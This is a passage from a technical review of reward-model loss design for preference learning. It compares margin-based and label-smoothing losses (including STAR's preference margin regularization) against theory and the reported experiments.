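|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 before this further training, so only the multiplied loss improved on that score. In the first run, the ordinary loss and the subtracted margin produced the same total, but the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8.

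This result makes it harder to explain Meta's decision to drop the margin for Llama 3 by the amount of data alone. Wang and colleagues had about half a per cent as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2, yet the subtracted margin gave no overall gain when training started from the general language model and only 0.3 points when it started from the rating model. However, they had removed pairs with an average preference near zero and pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, which may have left less for a margin to improve.

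The multiplied loss's lead is also less secure than it looks. For each setting, the researchers tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Because they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them, a difference of about one point could partly reflect lucky selection.

Their explanation for the lead is only partly convincing. They point out that a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 and a rating of 3 has a loss of 2.13 after subtraction but only 0.94 after multiplication, and they suggest that the higher loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. But training follows the slope of the loss, and at that gap the two slopes are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.81. Both widen the gap in the correct direction. The slopes differ more at a gap of −3, where multiplication corrects the misranked pair much more strongly,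 and at a gap of 3, where subtraction keeps pushing apart a correctly ranked pair whose gap is already large.

### Later comparisons disagree

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the multiplied loss because of this comparison, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses a gentler version that weights each pair by the square root of a preference magnitude. Neither choice is an independent test of whether multiplication works better than subtraction.

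In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the multiplied loss with the subtracted margin, using three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets. On RewardBench, the multiplied loss scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, averaging 76.8% against 75.4%. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the subtracted margin scored higher in four of the six, averaging 62.8% against 62.0%.

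In the setup closest to the earlier experiment, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the subtracted margin scored higher on both benchmarks, by 4.5 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RM-Bench. The smaller model or the training schedule may explain the reversal. Afsharrad and colleagues went through the data eight times and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped after one pass because more caused overfitting. All the 2026 results come from a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The main comparison also omits the ordinary loss, so it cannot show whether either use of the ratings helped.

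*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares a margin with the ordinary loss on a role-playing test of 500 questions, each with 5 to 10 responses. With the margin version, called "BT Model - w/ Margin", the overall score rose from 63.5 to 64.2 when the training data contained only role-play, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when general conversations were added. The name alone doesn't show whether this version demanded a minimum margin, because "margin" can also mean a multiplied weight. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) uses the word for both and labels the multiplied version "outside" to show where the number goes.

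### The case for and against a minimum

The argument for a minimum margin is that the ordinary loss ignores how strongly a rater prefers one response, treating "significantly better" and "negligibly better" identically. A margin based on the ratings trains the model to score the two responses further apart when the preference is clear. It also continues to train the model on clear pairs that it has only just ranked correctly, where a small change in the weights could reverse the ranking. Llama 2's accuracy gains on clear pairs are consistent with this argument.

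However, multiplying by the ratings uses the same information without demanding a wider gap, so the value of the ratings alone does not justify subtracting them. Subtraction is justified only if the wider gap it forces is useful, and direct comparisons of the two methods do not consistently show that it is. Subtraction also predictably enlarges gaps even when repeated preference comparisons would have revealed their correct size.

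The ratings may not be that reliable either. In the HelpSteer2 data, agreement between raters on the direction and strength of preferences was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying ratings, disputed pairs and pairs with no overall preference. Subtracting the raw ratings builds much of this disagreement into the targets.

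Another problem with calculating margins by subtracting one response's quality score from the other's is that the margin is zero when the scores are equal, even if raters prefer one response. Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Even accurate ratings would need to be converted into units of reward gap, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that hand-set margins have no underlying model of how people assign ratings. With a reward gap of zero and a margin of 1, the logistic formula gives each option a 27% chance of winning. The remaining 46% would make sense as the chance of a tie, but Llama 2's raters had to choose a winner.

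There is also some evidence that a margin does not teach a reward model preference strength very well. Afsharrad and colleagues took trained reward models, fitted cut-off points to their reward gaps and tried to predict people's ratings on 448 test pairs. The model with a subtracted margin gave exactly the right rating for 16.1% of pairs, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven levels. The model with the multiplied loss was exactly right for only 10.9%, which is worse than guessing, so the fitting procedure itself may have worked badly. The two models were within one level of the right rating for 48.7% and 37.1% of pairs, respectively.

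Their own method learns the cut-off points while it trains the reward model, and it reached 29.7% and 72.5% on the same test. Each rating corresponds to an interval of gaps, so the gap for a pair rated "slightly better" has to be above one cut-off point and below the next. The loss therefore imposes both a minimum margin and a cap, except for the strongest rating, which has no upper limit. The main version of this method had the highest average score in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

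When the thresholds are learned, they and the rewards can still grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further. In their experiments, both kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds.

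## What does a margin do to the decision boundary?

Bai and colleagues write that their margin cap, preference margin regularization (PMR), enforces a "more reasonable decision boundary" between preferred and rejected segments. A reward model's decision boundary is the set of pairs in which it gives both segments equal returns. Multiplying every gap in returns by the same factor does not move this boundary, so a margin must do more than rescale the gaps to rank new pairs better.

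With unlimited comparisons of every pair, neither a cap nor a minimum margin moves the decision boundary. With few labels, a cap can move the boundary a long way, but the new position is not always better.

### Unlimited comparisons

Suppose labellers repeatedly compare options A and B and prefer A with probability p, and the model can give the pair any reward gap. The ordinary loss is lowest when the gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which reproduces p exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) develops a theory of this case, in which a flexible enough reward model approximates the true preference probabilities as the data grow, as long as those probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1.

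Under PMR, A's average label is no longer p but

q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε,

so the best gap becomes log(q / (1 − q)). With a minimum margin of m on every comparison, the best gap is the one at which the comparisons that A won and those that B won pull equally hard:

p · σ(m − gap) = (1 − p) · σ(m + gap).

Neither PMR nor a minimum margin moves the decision boundary; they change only the model's confidence. If labellers prefer A 70% of the time, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 0.85, and the model predicts that A wins 70% of the time. PMR with ε = 0.05 gives a gap of 0.75 and a prediction of 68%, and a minimum margin of 1 gives 1.43 and 81%. If labellers are evenly split, all three gaps are zero. Whenever p is above one half, q is too, and at a gap of zero the comparisons that A won raise the gap more than those that B won lower it, so the gap is positive under all three losses.

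However, a reward model gives each option a single score, so the gaps between options aren't independent. Suppose A is truly 5 points better than C, and B is 2.4 better than D, which is 2.4 better than C. A is therefore 0.2 better than B. Labellers have compared A with C, B with D and D with C any number of times, but never A with B. The ordinary loss recovers all the scores. PMR at ε = 0.05 shrinks the gap of 5 to 2.82 and each gap of 2.4 to 1.95, which puts B ahead of A by about 1.1. A minimum margin of 1 widens the gaps to 5.99 and 3.32, which also puts B ahead, by about 0.6.

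Both losses cause this mistake because they don't change all gaps by the same proportion. A cap shrinks wide gaps the most, and a constant minimum margin stretches narrow gaps proportionally more than wide ones, so in each case two narrow gaps add up to more than one wide gap. Enough direct comparisons of A and B would correct their ranking, but pairs that labellers haven't compared could still be misranked, even with unlimited data on other pairs.

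### Where the ordinary loss leads when labels are few

With 100 labels and a large network, many reward functions rank every training pair correctly. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model's task "underdetermined" outside the data. The loss and the optimizer determine which of these functions the model learns.

Theorists understand this choice best for linear models. A linear reward model describes each segment by a list of features, such as distance covered or leg angle, and adds them up with a weight on each. The gap between two segments then depends only on how their features differ:

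gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is the preferred segment's value for a feature minus the rejected segment's value. Training comes down to logistic regression on these differences. The labels are separable if some choice of weights makes every gap positive.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that training with the ordinary loss moves the weights toward one particular direction. Under gradient descent with small enough steps, the weights grow without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the ratios between them approach those of the support vector machine, whose weights are the smallest that give every training pair a gap of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin direction, since no other weight vector of the same length makes the narrowest gap wider.

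This happens because, once the model ranks every pair correctly, the tail of the logistic loss makes each pair's effect on the weights shrink roughly as e^(−gap). A pair with a gap of 5 therefore has about 150 times the effect of a pair with a gap of 10. As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate training and turn the weights towards the direction that widens those gaps. The theorem covers models without an intercept, which suits reward models because any constant added to both returns cancels out of the gap.

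This weakens the argument that the ordinary loss is "ill-posed". The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges, and the direction alone determines the boundary. It also weakens a common sign of overfitting, a rising loss on held-out data. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the loss on held-out images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the growing weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. A rising held-out loss in a reward model may likewise mean that its gaps are too wide rather than that it ranks more pairs wrongly.

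### Why a subtracted margin drops out

When the gap is wide, subtracting a margin of m inside the logistic loss multiplies the pair's gradient by about e^m. A margin of 3 makes the gradient about 20 times as large, but widening the gap by 3 cancels this. Since all the gaps grow without bound, an extra 3 eventually makes no difference to the direction of the weights. This holds even if each pair has a different margin.

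*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for linear classifiers. It compares three changes to the loss intended to give rare classes wider margins. Adding a constant to the score or multiplying the loss by a weight does not affect the classifier's final direction, but multiplying the score inside the loss does. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that adding a constant amounts to ordinary training followed by a shift in the classifier's biases, but a reward gap has no bias to shift.

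With separable preference labels, then, Llama 2's subtracted margin and the multiplied loss of *HelpSteer2-Preference* would both end up with the same boundary as the ordinary loss. To get a lasting effect, a designer could divide the gap by the strength rating inside the loss. A pair rated 3 would then end up with a required gap three times as wide as a pair rated 1. But at the start of training, dividing the gap weakens the gradient on the pairs it is supposed to favour. Kini and colleagues found the same problem with their multiplied scores and used added constants to counter it.

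The effect also fades in nonlinear networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the class weights had no clear relation to the networks' predictions. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same prediction, slightly more than the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect, since it stops the parameter growth that makes the class weights irrelevant. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021)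 later gave a formal account of these findings.

Reward models rarely train for that long, though. The weights approach their final direction slowly, with an error that shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, and developers of language reward models often stop after a single pass through the data. Human labels also contradict each other, which stops the gaps from growing, so a subtracted margin keeps its influence. The small gains in Llama 2's accuracy are therefore consistent with the theory. They suggest that the benefit of a minimum margin depends on when training stops, which could help explain why later comparisons disagree.

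### Two examples in which the cap and the ordinary loss disagree

A cap changes the final direction of the weights. If some choice of weights gives every training pair exactly PMR's target gap, 2.94 at the default setting, training ends at those weights. The ordinary loss makes the narrowest gap as wide as possible for a given size of weights, whereas PMR pushes all the gaps toward the same size.

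The following hypothetical examples each have two features. The labeller cares only about feature 1, which has a true weight of 1. Feature 2 is a nuisance feature that happens to differ between the segments. The numbers in brackets are the differences in features 1 and 2.

| | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | (1, 1) and (4, 0) | (1, 2) and (1, 1) |
| True gaps | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
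| Weights under the cap | 0.74 and 2.21 | 2.94 and 0 |
| Maximum-margin weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| New pair | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Gap under the cap | −0.74, wrong | 2.94, right |
| Gap under maximum margin | 0.5, right | −0.5, wrong |

Of the unequal pairs, (4, 0) differs only in feature 1, so the model has to set that feature's weight to 0.74 to give the pair a gap of 2.94. Feature 1 then contributes only 0.74 to the gap for (1, 1), and the model makes up the other 2.21 by putting that weight on feature 2, the nuisance. In effect, it treats the weak preference as being as strong as the other one and credits the difference to the wrong feature. When a new pair has more of feature 1 but less of feature 2, the model ranks it wrongly. The maximum-margin weights give the strong pair twice the gap of the weak one, which is enough to rank the new pair correctly.

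The same tendency helps with the equal pairs. The training pairs differ in feature 2 but should have the same gap, which is possible only if feature 2 has no weight. Training with the cap therefore recovers the true direction exactly, while the maximum-margin weights still rely on feature 2 and misrank the new pair.

Using a single target for every pair therefore assumes that all preferences are equally strong. A scripted teacher's labels don't correct this assumption, because they show only which segment won. If each pair's target equalled its true gap, the cap would recover the true direction in both examples.

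Changing ε does not help. At ε = 0.01, the target rises to 4.60 and the weights for the unequal pairs become 1.15 and 3.45, which point in the same direction as before and still rank the new pair wrongly. Stopping early would help with the unequal pairs. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent goes in the same direction under the ordinary loss, PMR and a constant minimum margin, and this direction ranks the new pair correctly. The ranking becomes wrong under PMR only later, when the strong pair has reached the target and training is still pushing the weak pair towards it. With the equal pairs, the first step gives the wrong ranking under all three losses, and PMR needs further training to correct it.

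The choice of optimizer makes no difference in these two examples, although it can in others. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that training on the ordinary loss with Adam leads to a different kind of maximum margin, one that limits the largest weight instead of the length of the weight vector. The weights are still equal in both examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam processes one training example at a time, the direction of the weight vector can also depend on the dataset.

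### When equal strength is a fair assumption

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses the same contrast for large datasets. It covers linear classifiers trained with label smoothing or a similar penalty on large scores. These penalties give every example the same finite target, so the best direction is the one in which the scores cluster most tightly relative to their average. For normally distributed data, this is the direction given by Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that puts less weight on features that vary a lot within a class.

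The benefit is largest when the true signal is equally strong in every example and only the irrelevant features vary, as with the equal pairs above. There, label smoothing halves the number of examples needed to find the true direction, from two per feature to one. When the strength of the signal also varies, the benefit depends on how much it varies and on how noisy the other features are. Beck and colleagues also found that adding even a weak penalty changes the direction abruptly, and that strengthening it further mostly changes the size of the weights. If this carries over to reward models, whether to use a cap matters more for ranking than the choice of ε.

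PMR uses a technique from classification, where it is more natural to assume that all labels are equally strong. One photograph of a plane is not normally more of a plane than another. But segments of a running cheetah differ in how fast it runs, and a reward model has to learn these differences to be useful to the agent. PMR may still work well if the true reward gaps are similar across the labelled pairs.

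The conflict between the two losses can also disappear when a model has far more features than labels. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang et al., 2020) shows that in a linear model with enough suitably spread features, the maximum-margin solution puts every training example exactly at the margin. Every example then has the same score, as a cap requires, so PMR would change only the size of the weights.

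Having more than 100,000 weights and only 100 labels is not enough to show that this applies to a reward network. In an illustration by Muthukumar and colleagues with 32 examples and 16,384 features, the two solutions agreed only if the scale of the features did not fall off too steeply from one to the next. The joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot are strongly related to each other, so a few combinations of features may well dominate.

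A maximum margin also does not guarantee good rankings, as the equal pairs show. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains the success of the ordinary loss using theorems that bound the error of large-margin classifiers. Muthukumar and colleagues call such explanations misleading because the bounds are uninformative for the heavily overparameterized models they tested.

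This is less certain for deep networks, which learn their features as well as the weights on them. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth. *Position* (2026) describes a further extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. The extension doesn't quite apply to the reward networks of Bai and colleagues, because the limits on each step's reward stop the gaps from growing forever.

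### What label smoothing does inside deep networks

Because PMR is label smoothing with two classes, label smoothing experiments on image classifiers give some idea of what PMR might do to a deep reward model. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and from 0.071 to 0.035 on the larger ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

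Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by a constant after training worked at least as well, with mismatches of 0.021 and 0.022. For a reward model, this would mean dividing every reward by the same number, which cannot change a ranking. Overconfidence alone is a weak reason to use a cap, since a designer with some spare labels can fix it after training. Smoothing is also less dependable in language models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that it can preserve calibration during fine-tuning but helps much less in some settings, depending on the size of the model's internal layers and vocabulary.

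Smoothing also changes the features a network learns. Müller and colleagues plotted the last layer before the output and saw that examples of the same class formed much tighter clusters with smoothing. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that this clustering happens faster and goes further with smoothing, and that the smoothed networks made fewer mistakes on test images. Their explanation is that smoothing makes a network treat all the wrong classes alike, which spreads the classes evenly apart. This can't explain a benefit in preference learning, where each pair has only one wrong answer.

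Tightening the clusters discards information about how examples differ within a class, which makes a network's outputs less useful for training another network. Müller and colleagues trained large networks to recognize handwritten digits, then trained smaller networks to imitate their outputs. Without smoothing, the large network misread 0.67% of test digits and its imitator 0.74%. With smoothing, the large network's error fell to 0.59%, but its imitator's rose to 0.91%. For pictures of planes and dogs, the researchers also estimated how much could be learned about a particular picture from the difference between its two class scores. Late in training with smoothing, little could be learned beyond which of the two classes the picture belonged to.

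The equivalent loss in a reward model would be serious, because the learned gap would show only which segment is preferred, not how strongly. An agent trained on such rewards would be in a similar position to the imitating network. The loss may not carry over, however, because a reward model must score many overlapping segments consistently, which prevents it from making all gaps equal. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) also disputes how harmful the effect is for classifiers, because smoothing moves similar classes further apart, making them easier to distinguish.

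There is stronger evidence that smoothing distorts how a model ranks its predictions by confidence. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers could set aside the cases they were likely to get wrong. Smoothing made them consistently worse at this, even when it improved their overall accuracy. To keep errors to 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

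PMR's penalty of ε per unit of gap shows why this happens. The penalty pulls the gap down by ε when the label agrees with the model's ranking and pushes it up by ε when the label disagrees. When the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about a pair, the average pull is 0.8ε, but when it has a 40% chance, the pull is only 0.2ε. Smoothing therefore holds back the gaps that should be wide more than the doubtful ones. With unlimited data, a flexible model would still put the gaps in the right order, as the formula for q implies. Xia and colleagues argue that real networks do not fit all their data equally well, which makes the order less accurate.

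### Rankings by smoothed reward models

One could test the claim about the boundary directly by training reward models with and without a cap and counting how many new pairs each ranks correctly. The main ablations of Bai and colleagues instead compare the learned rewards with the true rewards over time and report agent performance. Better-scaled rewards can improve both measures even if the boundary doesn't move.

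*GRAM* (2025) reports accuracy for a different kind of reward model, a language model trained to judge pairs of responses by generating its verdict as text. Ordinary label smoothing raised the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. The paper's own version of smoothing reached 70.6% and 83.6%.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) found larger gains in a reward model for music. The researchers first trained the model on machine-produced labels and then fine-tuned it on human preferences. Smoothing the machine's labels raised the final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% for musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% for how well the music followed instructions. The researchers attribute the unsmoothed model's lower accuracy to overconfidence caused by a mismatch between the machine-labelled and human-labelled data. Smoothing also made the result less sensitive to when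 the first stage of training stopped.

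## Does limiting the margin help agents trained on few preferences?

STAR, which includes the margin cap, outperforms earlier PbRL methods on most of the simulated tasks tested when labels are scarce but correct. The cap seems to contribute to this lead, but the evidence for its separate effect comes mainly from one ablation on three tasks, reported without error bars.

### Results with a scripted teacher

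Bai and colleagues tested STAR on six tasks in which the agent gathers its own experience. Three come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), where simulated bodies learn to walk or run. The other three come from Meta-World, where a robot arm presses a button, opens a window or sweeps a ball into a hole. A scripted teacher that never made mistakes labelled 100 pairs each for Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker Walk, 1,000 for Quadruped Walk and 4,000 for Sweep Into. The reward model consisted of three networks, and the teacher labelled pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed. The researchers ran each method five times per task, with a default ε of 0.05.

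The comparison includes three earlier methods. PEBBLE first trains the agent without labels, rewarding it for reaching varied states, so the first labelled pairs already cover a range of behaviour. It also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience each time the reward model changes. SURF builds on PEBBLE by generating labels for extra pairs automatically and cropping segments to create more training examples. MRN adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the agent learns from it.

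The scores below are relative to SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means that an agent did as well as SAC.

| Method | DMControl | Meta-World | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than MRN's, the gain Bai and colleagues highlight for online learning. About four fifths of that lead comes from Meta-World. STAR is only 13% ahead on DMControl.

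STAR's perfect score on Meta-World does not mean that it solved every task. In the ablation, the full method succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at Window Open and 81.2% at Sweep Into. Unless those figures come from a different stage of training, SAC must also have fallen well short of 100% on at least one task.

PEBBLE's low score on Meta-World partly reflects how few labels it had. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained PEBBLE on Button Press with a budget of 10,000 labels, a hundred times as many as Bai and colleagues used. With an error-free teacher, PEBBLE succeeded every time in all five runs. The STAR experiments are therefore a suitable test of a margin cap, since they show what happens when a standard method has too few labels.

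Bai and colleagues also report results on six box-pushing puzzles and three construction tasks, all with discrete actions and 300 to 1,000 labels each. On one construction task, STAR passed PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the training samples.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the cap. STAR also adds a second regularizer to PEBBLE's procedure, and for continuous control it is described as using TD3 as its learning algorithm, while PEBBLE uses SAC. Either difference could account for part of STAR's lead.

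### Separating the cap from the other regularizer

The second regularizer, policy regularization, addresses errors in the agent's value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. The value function learns partly from its own predictions about the next situation, so if it overrates an action the agent has never tried, the error spreads back to earlier situations. STAR trains another value function using only actions in the agent's stored experience, then penalizes the agent for departing from the actions that this conservative estimate favours. Bai and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the conservative estimate converges to a value no higher than the ordinary one.

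The ablation removes each regularizer separately, then both. The metric is the true episode return for Cheetah Run and the percentage of successful attempts for the other two tasks.

| Task | Neither | Cap alone | Policy regularization alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep Into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

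Capping the margin improves the result on all three tasks, with or without policy regularization. On Cheetah Run, the cap adds about 18% by itself and 17% on top of policy regularization. The corresponding gains are 31.2 and 15.0 percentage points on Window Open, and 9.8 and 21.5 on Sweep Into. Policy regularization alone does better than the cap alone on all three.

Using both techniques always beats using one, so Bai and colleagues can fairly call them complementary in that sense. But neither technique consistently appears to make the other more effective. Their combined gain on Window Open is 55.0 points, less than the 71.2-point sum of their separate gains, but on Sweep Into it is 39.6 points, more than the sum of 27.9.

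The missing error bars matter because PbRL results can vary widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained PEBBLE five times with an error-free teacher on Hammer, another Meta-World task, the average success rate was 37%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. If results on Sweep Into varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 28 points, which is larger than either gain from the cap on that task. But PEBBLE's results on Button Press didn't vary at all, so Hammer's results may be unusually variable.

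The ablation's consistency is more persuasive than any single difference. Agents trained with the cap did better than those trained without it in all six comparisons. If the cap had no effect and the runs were independent, this would happen about once in 64 attempts. But the ablation covers only three of the six online tasks, and Bai and colleagues don't explain why they chose those three.

The cap could improve an agent's performance without helping the reward model rank behaviour correctly. Smaller rewards can change how an agent learns, because the policy penalty doesn't shrink in proportion to them. The cap can also change which pairs the teacher labels, since the software selects pairs by comparing the three networks' predictions. After the first round, the capped and uncapped agents may therefore learn from different data.

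Two more experiments would help separate these explanations. One would train an ordinary reward model and divide its rewards by a constant. The other would train capped and uncapped reward models on the same fixed set of pairs. If the cap still helped in both, better ranking would be a more likely explanation.

The same problem of scale affects the evidence for policy regularization. On Cheetah Run, Bai and colleagues compared the agents' value estimates with the true returns over 10,000 states. SURF's estimates were 32% too high, MRN's 25% and STAR's 7%. They credit policy regularization with the improvement, but the value estimates are based on learned rewards and the true returns on the simulator's rewards. A cap that shrinks the learned rewards would lower the estimates even if it did nothing to correct the value function. In describing the test, they don't mention any rescaling that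 would rule this out.

### How the best setting depends on the task

Varying ε gives some direct evidence about the cap. Bai and colleagues found that even ε = 0.01 noticeably improved performance, while very large values made it worse. The benefit of light smoothing is consistent with Beck and colleagues' theoretical result that even a weak penalty on large scores changes the direction of a linear model's weights.

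Smaller values of ε worked best on Quadruped Walk and Sweep Into, which had 1,000 and 4,000 labels, while larger values helped on Cheetah Run and Button Press, which had 100 each. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models overfit less as the number of labels grows, so they need less smoothing. This would be expected if the cap reduces overfitting but permanently distorts the gaps.

In their 2024 paper, Bai and colleagues attributed a similar pattern to task difficulty, with harder tasks favouring less smoothing. Comparing the tasks can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers generally gave harder tasks more labels. They would need to vary both ε and the number of labels on a single task to find out.

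An experiment on Walker Walk compared STAR with other methods at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels, and STAR performed best at every count. The experiment compares complete methods, so it doesn't show whether the contribution of STAR's margin cap shrinks as the number of labels grows.

The ablation doesn't answer the question either. Without policy regularization, the cap improved performance more on Window Open, which had 100 labels, than on Sweep Into, which had 4,000, but the order reversed with policy regularization. The two tasks also differ in much more than the number of labels, and 4,000 may still be few for a task as hard as Sweep Into.

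Choosing ε would be harder outside a simulator. Bai and colleagues could compare settings by the agent's true score, but someone who needs preference labels usually has no true reward. They could instead hold back some labels and see which setting produces the reward model that predicts them best. With 100 labels, holding back 20 would give only a rough test, since the measured accuracy of a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The finding that ε = 0.01 already helps suggests that a cautious setting may be worth trying without a search.

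### Whether the learned rewards improve

Bai and colleagues also plotted the learned and true rewards over time on Cheetah Run and Window Open. The learned reward followed the true one more closely and fluctuated less with the cap than without it.

This is the most direct evidence that the cap improves the reward model itself. The plots use normalized rewards, so a difference in overall scale cannot explain the result. They also show the reward at each step, which the agent trains on, while the teacher's labels only compare whole segments.

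But the plots show example runs on only two tasks, with no correlation or average error. According to the caption, the behaviour comes from an agent trained with STAR. If the researchers scored the uncapped reward model on the same behaviour, they put it at a disadvantage, because it was trained alongside a different agent and may never have seen similar situations.

An ordinary reward model can also track the true reward fairly well. *B-Pref* includes similar plots for PEBBLE with an error-free teacher and describes the learned rewards as reasonably well aligned with the true ones in every environment tested. Its plots use different label counts from the STAR experiments, so both sets of results may be right.

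Bai and colleagues don't report how many new pairs either model ranks correctly, although a scripted teacher could easily have labelled thousands of extra pairs. Their claim that the cap helps the model generalize to unseen pairs therefore rests on the reward plots and the agents' performance.

The music experiments in *CMI-RewardBench* show why it matters to test reward models on fresh data. As the unsmoothed model trained on machine-made labels, its loss stayed stable on held-out pairs labelled the same way but rose substantially on pairs that people had judged. A similar test of STAR could use pairs from later in the agent's training, when its behaviour no longer resembles the behaviour in the early comparisons.

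### Results with human labels

In the offline experiments, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A person with experience of robotic tasks provided the preference labels by comparing pairs of three-second clips, and could call them equal. Each task has between 100 and 1,000 labels.

The tasks fall into three groups of four. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and gets no reward until it is close. In the locomotion tasks, robots walk or hop. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin. The main methods compared with STAR are Preference Transformer (PT), whose reward model is a transformer; Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which has no separate reward model; and DTR, which balances staying close to the recorded behaviour against choosing actions with high learned rewards. The last column shows IQL, an offline algorithm trained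 on the true reward.

| Tasks | PT | IPL | DTR | STAR | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 49.35 | 16.72 | 55.85 | 58.67 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 83.72 | 79.13 | 88.66 | 91.52 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite | 74.66 | 79.3 | 74.26 | 77.0 | 78.56 |

STAR leads DTR by 5.0% on AntMaze and 3.2% on locomotion, but trails IPL by 2.9% on Robosuite. These differences are far smaller than the 29.7% improvement over "state-of-the-art methods" that Bai and colleagues report in their abstract.

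The larger figure matches STAR's lead over IPL when the three averages are added up, which gives 227.19 for STAR and 175.15 for IPL, a difference of 29.7%. Most of that gap comes from AntMaze, where IPL does very badly. By the same calculation, STAR leads PT by 9.4% and DTR, the strongest competitor overall, by only 3.8%. Bai and colleagues attribute the 29.7% to D4RL, which includes AntMaze and the locomotion tasks but not Robosuite. On those two groups alone, STAR's lead over DTR is 3.9%.

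That small lead is at least consistent, since STAR has a higher average score than DTR on each of the 12 tasks. On eight of them, STAR has the highest score of any preference-based method in the 2025 table. The 2024 version also included a reward model based on an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, and that model beat STAR on one of those eight.

The results on individual tasks are too noisy to support strong conclusions. On the four mazes, STAR's lead over DTR ranges from 0.9 to 4.7 points, while STAR's results have standard deviations of 10 to 17. If each average covers 15 independent results, chance alone would typically move it by 2.6 to 4.5 points.

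It isn't entirely clear what those 15 results are. Bai and colleagues called them runs in 2024 and episodes in 2025, although the scores are the same. They can't be single attempts at a maze, because STAR scores 69.0 on one maze, while ten successes out of 15 would give 66.7 and eleven would give 73.3. Each result is probably an average of several attempts. It matters more whether the 15 results come from separately trained agents, since repeated tests of one agent would not show how much results vary between training runs.

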